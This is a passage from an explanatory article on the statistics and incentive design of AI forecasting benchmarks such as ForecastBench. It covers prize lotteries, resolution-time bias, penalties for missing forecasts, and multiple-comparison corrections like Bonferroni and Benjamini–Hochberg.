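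*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* suggests a lottery instead, in which better scores earn more tickets. The organisers still have to choose how much the number of tickets depends on the score. Too weak a link gives forecasters little reason to work hard, and too strong a link encourages them to gamble again. Neither scheme helps when the real prize is publicity, because a company that can advertise first place and keep quiet about its other results has a reason to gamble however the organisers divide the money.

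### Waiting for enough answers

ForecastBench's 50-day wait gives questions time to resolve. The first answers come in after 14 days, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, first took part on August 31, 2025, and Bastani and colleagues scheduled it to appear 50 days later, on October 20.

Even after fifty days, the sample of resolved questions is biased, because questions about whether something will happen by a distant deadline resolve early only if the answer is "yes". Early market rankings can therefore favour systems that overestimate the chance of change. Subtracting the market's score doesn't correct this, because a system that always forecasts slightly above the market price outscores the market on every early "yes".

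Waiting for questions to resolve also slows down developers, who want to know quickly whether a change has helped. FutureSearch calls live rankings "the slowest feedback loop in AI" and did most of its development on questions that had already resolved. This is much faster, but it brings back the risk of leaked answers.

ForecastBench's 95% coverage rule also has a drawback, because each missing forecast is filled in at 50% and scores 0.25. If a system that normally averages 0.10 fails to answer 5% of the questions, its average worsens by 0.0075, more than Cassi's 0.005 lead over the superforecasters on market questions. A software fault could therefore outweigh a difference in skill. Filling gaps with the crowd's median, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proposes, would reduce the penalty, but then a weak system would do best by answering nothing.

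### Testing many entries at once

With enough entries, some will score well by chance. If 100 equally skilled systems each have a standard error of 0.01 in Brier score, the top scorer will typically appear about 0.025 better than it is. The leader's score therefore overstates its skill even when nobody gambles.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 527 entries that Dominus compared with the market price, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.01%. Detecting a true edge of 0.02 would then take about 1,180 questions instead of 348. The correction prevents false alarms but makes a benchmark likely to miss systems that really are better.

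Dominus used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. Dominus applied it separately to entries that beat the market and entries that lost to it, and none of those that beat the market passed. If both groups had been corrected together, the hundreds of clear losers would have raised the threshold to about 4%, and Cassi and the superforecasters would probably have passed. An organiser should therefore choose the set of tests before looking at the results.
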